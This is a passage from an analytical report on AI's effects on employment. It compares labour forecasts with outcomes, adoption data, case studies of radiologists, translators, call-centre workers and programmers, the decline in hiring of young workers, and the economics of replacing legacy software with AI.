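Robusto, writing for the policy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, argues that economists rely too much on comparisons with earlier technologies. He first cites the speed of adoption, estimating that generative AI took about five years to go from its main breakthrough to widespread use, compared with 70 for the steam engine and 12 for the internet. He admits that these dates are open to dispute. He dates AI's breakthrough to 2017, with the design behind today's language models, although researchers had already worked on neural networks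 for decades. He also cites surveys in which the share of businesses regularly using generative AI rose from 33% to over 70% in about a year, but a business counts as a user even if it applies AI to a tiny part of its work.

Robusto's other, stronger argument is that AI might learn the new kinds of work it creates, because it is more adaptable than older machines, a quality he calls "plasticity". Older machines could do only what their makers had designed them for, so people could move into the new work the machines created, such as repairing power looms. If AI learned the new work too, McKinsey's expectation that new work would make up for lost work would be too optimistic. Employers would still need time to adopt AI for the new tasks, so the argument challenges the assumption about what work remains but not the one about speed.

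### The assumptions compared

Amodei made the claim in a brief public statement without spelling out the assumptions, so the entries for Amodei list the conditions the claim would need to come true.

| Forecast | Prediction and deadline | Cost | Speed of adoption | Differences between users | Work that remains |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Frey and Osborne (2013) | 47% of US jobs at high risk, perhaps in a decade or two | Left out | Left out | None within an occupation | Work that needs dexterity, creativity or social skill |
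| Eloundou and colleagues (2023) | 19% of US workers have at least half their tasks exposed; no deadline | Left out | Left out | None within an occupation | Unexposed tasks, and part of the exposed ones |
| McKinsey (2023) | About 30% of US working hours automated by 2030 | AI must cost less than wages | Gradual | Mainly differences in wages and tasks | Old tasks plus enough new ones to offset losses |
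| AI researchers, surveyed by AI Impacts | 50% chance that machines can do every task by 2047 and every occupation by 2116 | Machines must be cheaper than people | Left out | Left out | Work where being human is an advantage |
| Economists, surveyed by the Forecasting Research Institute | With rapid AI progress, participation of 59.1% in 2030 and 55% in 2050 | Energy, chips and construction limit supply | Slow, as with earlier technologies | Large between sectors | Most current employment |
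| Amodei (2025) | Half of entry-level white-collar jobs gone and unemployment of 10–20% by 2030 | Low for nearly all employers | A few years | Small among employers of junior staff | Senior and manual work, at least at first |
| Narayanan and Kapoor (2025) | Large effects over decades; no fixed deadline | Falling, but not the main obstacle | Limited by people and organisations | Large, especially where mistakes are dangerous | Directing and checking AI, and new kinds of work |

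The exposure studies and the survey of AI researchers leave out adoption, so they can't conflict with slow-diffusion forecasts. Someone could accept that machines will be able to do every task by 2047 and still expect most people to have jobs in 2050. Amodei's forecast does conflict with Narayanan and Kapoor's, mainly over how long employers will take to adopt AI and how much employers differ from one another.

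### Forecasts of capability and revenue were mostly too low

In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Todd (2026) compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. Superforecasters and the public had expected far too little progress. AI experts came closer but still expected too little, while company leaders expected slightly too much.

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
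|---|---|---|
| Score on FrontierMath, a test of very hard mathematics | 32% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 94% by September 2026 |
| Score on LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming test | 23% by the end of 2026 (Todd's own) | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Length of software task, in human working time, that AI completes 80% of the time | 3 hours by the end of 2026 (most forecasters) | 3 hours by April 2026 |
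| AI solves a famous open problem in mathematics | About 2054 (median of over 1,000 AI researchers) | September 2026, by Todd's count |
| Combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic | $90 billion by the end of 2026 (superforecasters) | $100 billion by July 2026 |
| Share of work tasks done with AI's help | 4% by the end of 2025 (most forecasters) | 5.7% |

The date in the mathematics forecast was about 28 years too late if we count, as Todd does, an AI solution to one of the Millennium Prize problems in September 2026. Todd's own estimate, made much later, was a 7% chance by the end of 2027. Longer-range forecasts of the same kind are still unresolved. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, the median superforecaster expected AI to manage eight-hour software tasks by 2028, the median expert by 2030 and the median member of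 the public by 2037.

Todd gives two reasons why his own forecasts were too low. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often predicted something halfway between the new trend and the old one. He also misjudged how scores rise, which is the same mistake as drawing a straight line through the first few points of an S-shaped curve. On the curve Todd describes, going from 2% to 4% is as large a step as going from 10% to 20%, so a steady rate of progress soon produces large jumps.

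The forecasts in Todd's comparison are not a random sample. Several are Todd's own, and forecasts of test scores are easier to check than forecasts of qualities like judgement or reliability. But the errors are large, and most are in the same direction.

The last two rows of the table measure purchases and use, which also grew faster than expected. Neither measures replacement, because a customer may pay for AI to do work that nobody did before, and a worker who gets help with a task still has the job. Use was also far lower than test scores at the end of 2025, when AI could answer 40% of the FrontierMath problems but helped with fewer than 6% of work tasks.

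### Forecasts of substitution have more often been too fast

Few people have checked forecasts of substitution against outcomes. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026), an anonymous website, tracks 11 prominent predictions and had graded five of them by September 2026. The only success was a prediction about AI's capability rather than substitution, that it would reach gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025.

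The other four forecasts expected change too soon. Musk's prediction that AI would be smarter than any human by the end of 2025 was also about capability. The remaining three were about the use of AI in real work: Geoffrey Hinton's forecast about radiologists, Amodei's that AI would write 90% of code by the end of 2025, and one by Sam Altman, the head of OpenAI, that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025.

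Three misses are weak evidence of a general bias. The site collects the "loudest" predictions, and bold forecasts with short deadlines are especially likely to fail. It also grades a forecast that comes true a year late the same as one that never comes true. According to Todd, events that company leaders predicted within six months usually happened within six to 18 months, which is a modest error for anyone planning a decade ahead.

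Forecasts of AI capability have not always underestimated progress. In 1965 Herbert Simon predicted that machines would be capable of any human work within 20 years. He was too optimistic, and by much more than recent forecasts have been off.

Cautious forecasts of substitution have done better than cautious forecasts of capability. Todd reports that most forecasters, himself included, expected no large effect on employment or economic growth by now, and that there has been none. Forecasters who were badly wrong about mathematics could therefore still be right about jobs, and raising their forecasts of the effect on employment because their capability forecasts were too low would have made them less accurate.

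That success was fairly easy, however, because large economies seldom change much in 18 months. We can't use it to tell whether a substitution will take forty years or is about to speed up, as the switch to satellite navigation once did. The forecasts that disagree most about jobs have deadlines of 2030 or later, so nobody can score them yet.

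## Where has AI replaced human work so far, and where has it not?

By mid-2026, 45% of American workers used generative AI (systems that produce text, images or code) at work. Payroll records showed no general loss of jobs in the occupations most exposed to it. However, fewer people in their early twenties were entering those occupations, and economists disagree about how much of that decline AI caused.

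### How many people and firms use AI?

AI use has grown on every American measure, but the level depends on what each survey counts. The table's figures for workers come from a quarterly national survey, as reported by FRED, the data service of the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, in *Generative Artificial Intelligence, Adoption Rate for Work* (2026) and by the FRED Blog in *Does generative AI save time at work?*. The figures for businesses come from the Census Bureau, as reported in Kent Applied's *Healthcare's AI use, every two weeks* and Willison's *The U.S. Census Bureau and "Super Intelligence"* (2026).

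| United States | Earlier figure | Latest figure |
|---|---|---|
| Workers who use generative AI for their job | 33.3% (third quarter of 2024) | 45.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Workers who used it for work in the past week | 28.2% (third quarter of 2024) | 39.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Work hours in which people used it | 4.1% (late 2024) | 6.3% (second quarter of 2026) |
| Work hours saved, by workers' own estimates | 1.6% (late 2024) | 2.2% (second quarter of 2026) |
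| Businesses that use AI for any purpose | 17.3% (November 2025) | 24.6% (September–October 2026) |
| Businesses with at least 250 employees that do | about 30% (February 2026) | 40.7% (October 2026) |

Other estimates for businesses are much higher, and *AI adoption in 2026* (Benaich, 2026) compares two of them with the Census figures. In September 2026, 55.9% of the American businesses in the payment records of the finance company Ramp paid for an AI product. In a McKinsey survey, nearly nine in ten respondents said their organisation used AI regularly, but 36% of respondents worked for organisations with revenue above $1 billion. The Census Bureau, by contrast, counts all firms equally, regardless of size. Around the end of 2025 it found that 18% of firms used AI, but those firms employed 32% of workers (Bonney, Breaux and colleagues, 2026, *The Microstructure of AI Diffusion*).

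The Census Bureau has also changed its question about AI use, which makes its figures hard to compare over time. Until November 2025 it asked only about AI used in "producing goods or services", and about 10% of businesses said yes. It then asked about any business function, and the figure rose to around 18%. In October 2026 it changed the question again, after an executive order replaced the term "artificial intelligence" with "super intelligence", so later answers may not be comparable either.

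People took up generative AI faster than the personal computer or the internet. In *The Rapid Adoption of Generative AI* (2024), Bick, Blandin and Deming found that nearly 40% of working-age Americans used it about two years after its first mass-market product, compared with about 20% for the internet after two years and about 20% for the PC after three. At work, however, AI had spread only about as fast as the PC, even though employers had to buy PCs, while workers could open a chatbot on a computer they already had. Europeans have been slower. In early 2026, 43.0% of American workers used AI for their jobs, compared with 36.3% in Britain and 25.6% in Italy, according to the St. Louis Fed.

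The share of working hours is a better guide to substitution than the number of users. AI helped with only 6.3% of American work hours in the second quarter of 2026. Even if AI had done all the work in those hours, its share would still be below the 10% from which takeover time is measured. If the share of assisted hours kept growing along a Fisher–Pry curve at its recent pace, the takeover time would be roughly 15 to 17 years. Two early survey figures are too few to support a forecast, especially while AI is changing so fast, but they don't yet suggest a takeover within five years.

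*What Work Does Generative AI Do?* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) describes the use of AI at work as "widespread but shallow". The researchers showed workers the ten most important tasks for their occupation and asked which ones they did and which they used AI for. More than 20% of workers used AI in four out of five occupations, but more than 70% used it in only one out of six. The share using AI did not reach 70% for any single task. People doing nearly identical work therefore differ a great deal in whether they use AI.

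Exposure scores explained between 5% and 53% of the differences in use between occupations, depending on the score. Clerical workers used AI less than their scores implied, perhaps because of privacy rules or limited technical skills. Bick and colleagues also found that experienced users used AI for more of their tasks. If people first learn to use AI for one obvious purpose and then try others, each person's use could grow even if few new people start.

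### What employers say AI has done

The Census Bureau has twice asked businesses whether AI changed their total employment over the previous six months. Between November 2025 and February 2026, 95.7% reported no change, 2.3% an increase and 2.0% a decrease, almost the same as two years earlier (Tabarrok, 2026, *AI and Employment*).

In the same survey, 44% of firms that used AI said it supplemented or improved work an employee already did. Only 10% said it performed a task an employee used to do, and 11% said it did something nobody had been doing.

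Of the firms using AI, 64% had changed nothing about the business in order to use it. This looks like an early stage of adoption, since American telephone companies could replace operators only after reorganising much of the work around them.

AI has taken over more tasks in the few firms where it replaces human work. Among firms where AI had taken over some employee tasks, the share reporting that it had taken over "a large number" rose from 2.4% to 7.1% in two years, and the share reporting "a moderate number" rose from 13% to 22%. Bonney and colleagues found that firms using AI in more parts of the business, and investing more in it, were more likely to report job cuts. After accounting for these two factors, they found no such link for firms whose workers used AI for more tasks.

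Employers' answers may miss some of AI's effect on hiring. A manager can count the people dismissed because of AI, but may not know how many the firm would have hired without it. The survey also asks about total employment, so a firm that hired two experienced engineers instead of two graduates would report no change.

### Radiologists

In 2016 the AI researcher Geoffrey Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists. He said it was "completely obvious" that AI would do better than radiologists within five years, or perhaps ten. The economist Joshua Gans, who was in the audience, distinguishes Hinton's prediction, which was about capability, from his advice, which depended on a forecast that AI would substitute for radiologists and hospitals would soon need fewer of them.

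By December 2025 the US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had authorised 1,039 AI tools for medical imaging, nearly 80% of the AI medical devices on its list, according to Applied Radiation Oncology's *Radiology AI Tools Dominate Latest FDA Device Approvals* (2026). By September 2026 the full list had grown to 1,614 devices, according to IntuitionLabs. Authorisation allows a company to sell a tool, so these figures don't show how many hospitals use one.

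Radiologists are nevertheless in short supply. Chicago Booth Review reports that the American College of Radiology calls the shortage a "crisis", and that patients at some hospitals and imaging centres have waited more than a month. Demand has grown partly because the population is ageing. The average American radiologist earned $571,000 in 2025, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez (2026) in *Fortune*. If medical schools and hospitals had stopped training radiologists, as Hinton advised, the shortage would now be much worse, since a new radiologist needs years of training.

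Software now does part of several tasks that radiologists used to do alone. It marks possible tumours, moves urgent scans up the queue, measures organs and drafts reports. Radiologists still compare the images with the patient's history, decide how urgent a finding is, explain it to other doctors and sign the report. They also now check what the software found. The radiologist Curtis Langlotz told Knowable Magazine that even a system that is more reliable on average will make some mistakes that a person wouldn't.

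This is strong evidence against Hinton's timetable, but weaker evidence about the future. The shortage shows that demand for scans grew faster than the supply of radiologists. We can't tell from it how many more radiologists hospitals would have wanted without AI, or what they would do if a system could reliably handle a whole case.

### Translators

Machine translation became useful years before chatbots, so there is a longer record of AI's effect on translators than on most occupations. In *Lost in Translation* (2025), Carl Benedikt Frey, co-author of the 47% forecast, and Pedro Llanos-Paredes compared American local labour markets with different rates of Google Translate use. For each extra percentage point of use, translator employment grew about 0.7 points more slowly. They estimated that without machine translation there would have been about 28,000 more translation jobs by 2023.

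Most of the lost translator jobs were ones that employers never created, so a count of translators would not have shown the loss. The estimate depends on the areas being otherwise similar, but places that took up Google Translate quickly may have differed in other ways that affected translators.

Freelancers have reported more direct losses. Britain's Society of Authors surveyed its members in early 2024 and found that 36% of translators had already lost work because of generative AI, while 43% said it had reduced the value of their income. These percentages may not apply to all translators, because many of the society's members translate books and those who had lost work may have been more likely to respond.

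Translators can also keep working but earn less, as the handloom weavers did. Many clients now send a machine translation and pay a lower rate for correcting it. Suppose a translator used to produce 2,500 words a day at 10 cents a word, earning $250. If the client now pays 5 cents a word for corrections and the translator can correct 4,000 words a day, the translator earns $200 a day, which is 20% less for handling 60% more text.

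### Call-centre workers

Global call-centre employment has fallen 5.3% from its December 2023 peak, according to *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking*, which the workforce data firm Revelio Labs published in October 2026. The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the spread of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries that Revelio studied, half of the workers who left call-centre jobs found other work in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

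The decline amounts to about 2% a year. Many people leave call-centre jobs every year, so employers could have cut this many jobs by not replacing everyone who left. The timing is consistent with an effect of AI but doesn't prove one, because companies have also moved customer service to websites and apps. Closure announcements often don't make the cause clear either. In February 2026 the clothing company H&M said it would lay off 181 workers at a call centre in Chicago, but its announcement didn't mention AI (Broady, Dunson and Barr, 2026, *Rethinking Automation Risk*).

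The industry is still growing in the Philippines, one of the main countries to which foreign companies send this work. Its trade association says that contact centres and other business-service firms added about 60,000 workers in 2025, according to The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?* (2026). This is compatible with Revelio's figure, because the Philippine total includes firms that do other office work, such as bookkeeping, and companies in rich countries may be cutting costs by moving calls abroad as well as by automating them. If so, cheap labour could delay automation in the Philippines, as cheap horses may have delayed tractors in the American South.

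### Programmers

AI now writes most of the code at the leading AI companies, but people still direct much of the work. Google DeepMind said in October 2026 that about 88% of its code changes still needed a person to steer or contribute, according to Decrypt's *Google Says AI Isn't Building Itself Yet*. AI can write most of the code even when people are involved in most changes, because a programmer may describe a change, let AI write all of it, and then test the result.

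Neither percentage measures how much human work remains. A change counts among the 88% whether a programmer spent a week on it or typed one sentence. The other 12% is closer to full substitution, although someone presumably still decided what the system should work on.

Employers have not cut back on programmers as a whole. *AI keeps stubbornly refusing to take our jobs* (Smith, 2026) reproduces a chart showing that software developers' share of the American labour force was close to its record high in August 2026 and rising steeply. Smith points out that developers now write less code and spend more time deciding what to build, instructing AI and fitting its code into products. Some also work on AI itself. Programming may be growing as weaving did in the nineteenth century, because its output became cheaper and people wanted much more of it.

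Employment of young software developers has fallen sharply while experienced ones have done well, a difference that the total doesn't show. The cause is again uncertain, because technology companies hired very heavily during the pandemic and slowed hiring afterwards.

### The fall in hiring of young workers

*Canaries in the Coal Mine?* (Brynjolfsson, Chandar and Chen, 2026) is the main study of young workers. It uses records from ADP, which runs payroll for many American employers. The researchers first published their results in August 2025 and have updated them to June 2026. They ranked occupations by the exposure scores of Eloundou and colleagues and divided them into five groups. The main sample follows the same firms from January 2021 and covers between 3.5 and 5 million employees each month.

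Between November 2022, when ChatGPT was released, and June 2026, employment among workers aged 22 to 25 fell by about 11% in the two groups of occupations most exposed to AI and rose by about 10% in the three least exposed groups. Young workers' employment in the exposed occupations was therefore 19% lower than if it had also grown by 10%. In data up to July 2025, the shortfall was 15%.

Experienced workers showed no comparable gap. Employment across all ages grew by about 6% in the whole sample and about 4% in the most exposed group, so there was no general loss of jobs.

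The gap came from hiring rather than dismissals. Young workers in exposed occupations became less likely to leave their jobs, voluntarily or not, and this decline was at least as large as in the least exposed occupations. Base pay hardly changed, though the data leave out bonuses and shares, which are important in some of these occupations.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues also used data on whether people handed tasks over to Anthropic's AI model Claude or worked through them with it. Young workers' employment fell most in occupations where people mostly handed tasks over. Where people mostly worked with AI, employment was flat or growing. This makes AI a more plausible cause, since a general slump in office work would not obviously follow that division.

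### Interest rates and other explanations

The Federal Reserve began to raise interest rates in March 2022, a few months before ChatGPT came out. Higher rates make firms more cautious about hiring, which hurts young people most because they are looking for a first job. The pandemic's disruption of education is another possible cause, because occupations exposed to AI employ many graduates.

Brynjolfsson and colleagues tested these explanations by comparing occupations that were similar in each respect. The table shows how much employment of 22-to-25-year-olds changed in the fifth of occupations most exposed to AI, relative to the least exposed fifth. The estimates use data from firms with records since 2018.

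| Differences between occupations taken into account | Relative change, November 2022 to June 2026 |
|---|---|
| None | −18% |
| Sensitivity to interest rates | −18% |
| How common remote work is | −15% |
| Share of workers with a degree | −9% |
| All three | −8%, which could be due to chance |

Interest rates made almost no difference. In *Canaries, Interest Rates, and Timing* (2026), Brynjolfsson and colleagues explain that the occupations most sensitive to interest rates, such as construction, tend to have little exposure to AI. However, their measure of sensitivity comes from earlier changes in interest rates and doesn't distinguish young workers from older ones, so it may miss part of the effect on graduates looking for office jobs.

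Education matters more, and its effect is hard to separate from AI's. Graduates make up no more than 35% of the workforce in any of the least exposed occupations. If AI is good at what people learn at university, then adjusting for education removes part of AI's own effect. If graduates are struggling for some other reason, the lower, adjusted estimate is closer to the truth. We can't tell from the data which is true, so the effect of exposure could plausibly be anywhere between the adjusted and unadjusted estimates, or smaller than both if they leave out another cause.

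Some of the decline in young workers' employment in AI-exposed occupations began too early for AI to have caused it. Early in the pandemic, their employment held up better in exposed occupations than in the least exposed ones, but from about mid-2020 it fell relative to those occupations. By November 2022 this relative employment was roughly back at its 2018–2019 level, and it has since fallen about 17 percentage points below that level. When Brynjolfsson and colleagues compared young workers within the same firms, the decline in the most exposed jobs became clear only in 2024. They accept that other factors probably explain at least part of the earlier fall.

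The effect may also be smaller in the country as a whole. Between 2022 and 2024, the gap between the most and least exposed occupations was 13% in the ADP data but 2% in a large government survey, and the survey's margin of error included zero. The two sources agreed closely for professional, information and financial services, and differed mainly in education, health and public administration.

In *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence*, Meng and Chen (2026) used public data to compare employment changes among workers aged 22 to 24 and those aged 35 to 44. For each age group, they measured the change in exposed industries relative to other industries, then took the difference between the two groups. By this measure, young workers' employment in exposed industries had fallen about 16% relative to older workers' by the end of 2025. The same calculation gives a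 fall of about 15% for the 2001 recession and its aftermath, and about 18% for the 2008–09 recession.

A fall of this size in young people's relative employment can therefore happen without generative AI. But in the earlier episodes, exposed industries shed older workers too. This time, older workers' employment held steady or grew slightly, and there has been no comparable recession. Meng and Chen conclude that young people probably have less access to exposed jobs than before, but that public data can't show why. Another of their estimates, from a household survey, fell from 12% to 2% when they combined the data differently, so the size of the effect is still very uncertain.

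### Studies that find little effect

Exposure indicates only where AI could be used. A more direct test is to compare employers that use AI with similar employers that don't. *Still Waters, Rapid Currents* (Humlum and Vestergaard, 2026) makes this comparison in Denmark. It links a late 2024 survey of 25,000 workers at 7,000 workplaces to official records of pay and hours. The survey covered 11 exposed occupations, including software development, customer support and journalism.

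Two years after ChatGPT's release, using chatbots had not measurably changed workers' earnings or hours on average. The estimates rule out an average effect of more than 2%. Young people's employment in occupations exposed to AI had fallen in Denmark, as in the United States, but workplaces that encouraged chatbot use had not cut their young staff more than other workplaces had.

This is the best evidence against blaming AI for the early part of the decline, but it has limits. About 40% of workers had used chatbots even where the employer did nothing to encourage it, so the two groups of workplaces differ less than they seem to. An employer might also stop hiring juniors because it expects to use AI later. And the data end in December 2024, before AI agents could complete long software tasks on their own.

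The Danish survey also found changes that would not show up in employment figures. Most chatbot users (85%) spent the time they saved on other tasks in the same job. Where employers encouraged chatbots, about 17% of users had taken on new tasks, such as checking AI's output, compared with 8% of users at other workplaces.

American studies of AI adoption have found different results on hiring. Meng and Chen cite one by Hosseini Maasoum and Lichtinger, which found that firms that had adopted AI hired junior staff more slowly, and another that linked an AI coding assistant to more hiring of entry-level software engineers. *Mind the Gap* (Bick, Blandin and colleagues, 2026) compared industries and found no clear link between AI adoption and employment in either the United States or Europe, though industries that used AI more had faster productivity growth.

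Broady and colleagues checked older forecasts against what happened between 2019 and 2024. Employment and pay grew overall in occupations where people could use AI for much of the work. Occupations that Frey and Osborne had rated as being at high or moderate risk of automation did worse than those at low risk. Their ranking may therefore have been somewhat informative, even though far fewer than 47% of jobs disappeared. But the period includes the pandemic, which hit many low-paid occupations for reasons unrelated to automation.

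### If hiring is the early sign

Weak hiring could be more important evidence of replacement than stable employment is against it, since investment in new farm horses collapsed long before the number of horses did. Suppose an occupation has 1,000 workers who each stay for 40 years, so employers hire 25 people a year to replace those who retire. If they cut hiring to 20 a year, the occupation has 985 workers after three years and 950 after ten, and eventually settles at 800. For the first few years, the change in the total would be too small to notice, and nobody would have lost a job.

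The total employment figures for 2026 are consistent with two very different futures. The fall in hiring could be temporary, with exposed occupations continuing to grow. Or employers could have already decided that they need fewer people, in which case the number of workers will fall as current ones retire. In an interview summarised in Slashdot's *Stanford Economist Now Believes an AI Job Apocalypse Is Unlikely* (2026), Brynjolfsson said he expects an unremarkable unemployment rate in 2030. But he also warns that firms that don't hire beginners will later lack experienced staff.

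So far, employment of young workers in AI-exposed occupations has fallen much less than horse breeding did. It is down 11% since 2022, while registrations of breeding horses fell by more than two-thirds in about ten years. A drop in hiring is also easier to reverse. Breeders needed about three years to produce a working horse, but an employer that turned away a graduate in 2024 can hire the same person in 2027. Young people's relative employment in exposed industries also fell by similar amounts during and after the recessions of 2001 and 2008–09, and those industries survived.

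Following the same generation as it ages would help to distinguish a delay in entering exposed occupations from a lasting loss. Most people who were 22 to 25 in late 2022 are now in their late twenties. If they only entered these occupations late, the employment gap between the most and least exposed occupations should close by that age, but if many never got in, the gap should persist as they get older. In firms with records going back to 2018, employment of 26-to-30-year-olds in the most exposed occupations had fallen by about 5% relative to the least exposed by June 2026, which could be due to chance. In firms with records going back to 2021, it had fallen by about 7%, which was probably not due to chance.

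## Which causes of persistence still hold for AI?

Seven causes of persistence recur in the histories of ships, mills, horses, watches and telephone exchanges: users differed, owners had sunk money in old equipment, complements were missing, tasks depended on one another, the old input became cheaper, some buyers preferred it, and laws or agreements protected it. AI seems to weaken some of these causes greatly and others hardly at all.

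### Differences between users

Early tractors could plough but couldn't weed corn, so corn farmers had to wait for a different machine. But a new language model is usually better than the last one at many tasks. One release can make AI worthwhile for lawyers, programmers and insurers in the same month, so groups that would once have switched decades apart might switch close together.

Users would still differ in how much a mistake costs them. Suppose a person does a task for $10 and AI does it for $1, but AI makes a serious mistake in an extra 2% of cases. If each mistake costs $100, the extra mistakes cost an average of $2 per task, and the user still saves $7 by switching. If each mistake costs $10,000, the extra mistakes cost an average of $200 per task, so the user keeps the person. That user should switch only once the extra mistakes fall below 0.09% of cases. Rapid progress in AI shortens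 the wait, but a hospital will probably still switch later than a greeting-card company.

People in the same occupation also rely on different skills. Autor and Thompson point out in *Beyond Job Displacement* that writing routine code is a chore for a senior software engineer but the main skill of a junior one. They expect AI to raise senior engineers' pay and lower junior engineers' pay. Thompson also thinks AI's effect on most occupations may be gradual rather than sudden, according to *AI Is Coming for Tasks Before It Comes for Jobs* (2026), Lorica's interview with him.

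### Does AI make it cheaper to switch?

A miller who changed to steam abandoned a dam and a water wheel, whereas an employer who replaces a bookkeeper with AI abandons much less, mainly the money spent on recruiting and training. The bookkeeper's skill is also a sunk investment, but the bookkeeper bears that loss. The employer's larger investment is often in old software and the procedures built around it.

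AI has made some old software much cheaper to replace. Programmers used to consider rewriting a large program from scratch a classic blunder, but *The Codebase Rewrite is Back* (Engineer's Codex, 2026) lists several companies that did it in 2026 with AI's help.

*Rewriting Bun in Rust* (Sumner, 2026) describes one of these projects. Bun is a tool for running and building JavaScript programs. Its creator, Jarred Sumner, wanted to move it from the programming language Zig to Rust, which prevents many memory errors. Under his supervision, up to 64 copies of Anthropic's model Claude working at once translated 535,496 lines in 11 days. The AI would have cost about $165,000 at public prices. Sumner thinks three engineers would have needed about a year to do the job by hand, during which they could have improved nothing else. If each engineer cost $300,000 a year, the AI cost about four-fifths less,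 not counting Sumner's own time.

GitHub used AI agents to rebuild the software that runs its Copilot agent, producing more than 800,000 lines of Rust in about 14.5 weeks. Stephen Toub, who led the work, estimated that it took around $120,000 in AI fees and three weeks of his own time, and that a whole team would once have needed a year or two. According to the summary of Toub's *Migrating the GitHub Copilot runtime to Rust, using Copilot* (2026), such a rewrite "wasn't affordable before agents". No person read all of the new code. Colleagues reviewed the work and connected the code to other products, although headlines credited a single engineer (Jovanović, *GitHub Copilot Runtime Rust Migration*, 2026).

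Anthropic owns Bun and GitHub sells Copilot, so both companies had an interest in a good result. But the new programs work. Sumner reports that the Rust version removed 128 old faults and introduced 19 new ones, all since fixed. Anthropic's coding tool has run on it since June, and Sumner says hardly anyone noticed the change.

Neither project seems to have put anyone out of a job. Sumner writes that the realistic alternative was to keep fixing the old code forever, so AI did work that the company would never have paid people to do.

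### Old business software is harder to replace

Bun was a favourable case because its team could easily check the result. Its tests made more than a million separate checks and were written in a language other than Zig or Rust, so the same tests worked on both versions. The makers of the Ladybird web browser also began their AI-assisted move to Rust with a part that had extensive tests, as Willison (2026) reports.

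Many banks and governments still depend on programs written in COBOL, a business programming language from 1960. These programs often run on mainframes, large computers built to process huge numbers of transactions. Banks spend up to 85% of their technology budgets on keeping old systems running, according to PYMNTS's *2 Engineers, Unlimited Tokens and Cisco's 98% Rewrite* (2026), so they have a lot to gain from replacing those systems.

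Translating COBOL is no longer the main difficulty. OpenAI's newest models mostly pass its tests of the language, but Tom Smith's *OpenAI Puts COBOL Migration to the Test* (2026) calls translation "only half the challenge". The new system must also reproduce the old one's arithmetic and business rules. Nordqvist's *COBOL still runs critical business systems* (2026) notes that some of those rules may exist only in the code and in the records it has processed.

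Engineers can't easily test for a rule that nobody wrote down. *Agentic Method for Deterministic Validation of Legacy Code Migration* (2026) reports that test data often cover only a few real situations, and that companies often have to run the old and new systems side by side until they trust the new one. A follow-up, *Certifying Repeatable Entry-Replay Witnesses for COBOL-to-Java Migration* (2026), extended the first paper's checking method from a program of 4,114 lines to one of 33,429. The researchers warn that passing their checks doesn't guarantee the old and new systems will behave identically in real use.

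Sumner estimates that Bun's rewrite took about 97% less time than it would have taken by hand. The time savings on mainframes have been smaller. *Learnings from COBOL modernization in the real world*, published by Amazon's cloud business, AWS, reports that the payments company Fiserv finished a mainframe project in 17 months instead of at least 29. That is a saving of about 40%, though AWS sells the tool Fiserv used.

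In *Migrating Legacy Like a North Star Engineer*, the software researcher Arie van Deursen calls it "dangerously naive" to suggest that a few engineers with AI can modernise systems of several million lines in months. He was responding to a Microsoft job advertisement that set a goal of a million lines per engineer per month. Bun's rewrite went faster than that, so the goal is possible for some software. His objection is much stronger for the government and financial systems he had in mind.

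AI can also prolong the life of an old system by making its code easier to maintain. Suppose a bank's old system costs 8 a year to run. A new one would cost 11 a year, 5 to run and 6 to pay for the rewrite, so the bank keeps the old one. If AI cuts the cost of the rewrite to 1 a year, the new system costs 6 a year and the bank should switch. But if easier maintenance also cuts the old system's running cost to 5.5, the bank should keep it.

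Companies are selling AI for both purposes. In September 2026, IBM introduced a tool that improves COBOL programs in place. The same month, PYMNTS's *OpenAI Hands Banks a Shortcut Around Billion-Dollar Core Rewrites* (2026) described AI that could give banks an alternative to replacing their oldest systems.

Mainframe sales don't yet show which use is winning. SiliconANGLE's *IBM cuts outlook as software and mainframe weakness weighs on results* (2026) reports that they fell by 42% in the second quarter of 2026 compared with a year earlier, when IBM had just launched a new model. IBM said that customers had moved money to AI hardware and that much of the demand was "deferred, not destroyed". One bad quarter is too little to show a lasting decline, and *IBM tops expectations as it struggles to bounce back* (Wheatley, 2026) reports that revenue from the division that includes mainframes rose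 by 4% in the next quarter.

### Missing complements and interdependent tasks

When AI speeds up one step of a process, the next step can become the limit. AI now finds security flaws in software much faster than people repair them. In November 2026, Infosecurity Magazine's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* reported on a public list of flaws that Anthropic's AI had found. The security firm VulnCheck counted 217 marked as fixed, about 4% of the total, and 4,866 more that Anthropic had reported to the software's maintainers. Some of the rest may have been reported recently or fixed without a record.

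Suppose a team spends 60 hours writing a program and 40 hours testing, approving and releasing it. If AI cuts the writing to 6 hours, the whole job takes 46 hours instead of 100. The writing is ten times as fast, but the job is only about twice as fast. Even if AI did the writing instantly, the job would still take 40 hours. Thompson told Lorica that more AI-written code doesn't necessarily mean more software releases.

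This limit lasts only while people have to do the slow step. At Bun, separate copies of Claude reviewed code that other copies had written. An automatic tester now sends the faults it finds to Claude, which proposes repairs for people to review. Sumner's team could speed up both steps because it controlled the whole program. Anthropic can't do the same for software that belongs to thousands of other organisations.

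Interdependence between tasks could even speed up substitution by AI. Automating call switching alone could have raised AT&T's costs, but a general AI system might take over all of a firm's linked tasks together. In that case, the firm may change nothing for years and then replace a whole department at once.

Teams of people and AI may also be temporary. Autor and Thompson give the example of chess, where a person and a computer together briefly played better than either alone, until computers improved so much that the person no longer helped. But unlike a chess program, which can make a move without anyone else's permission, an AI system that approves loans depends on other departments, outside firms and regulators.

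### Fixed costs and firms built around AI

In the simulation of American mills, a technology with low installation costs spread within a year. AI also seems to have low installation costs, since a two-person firm can use nearly the same model as a bank and pay only for what it uses.

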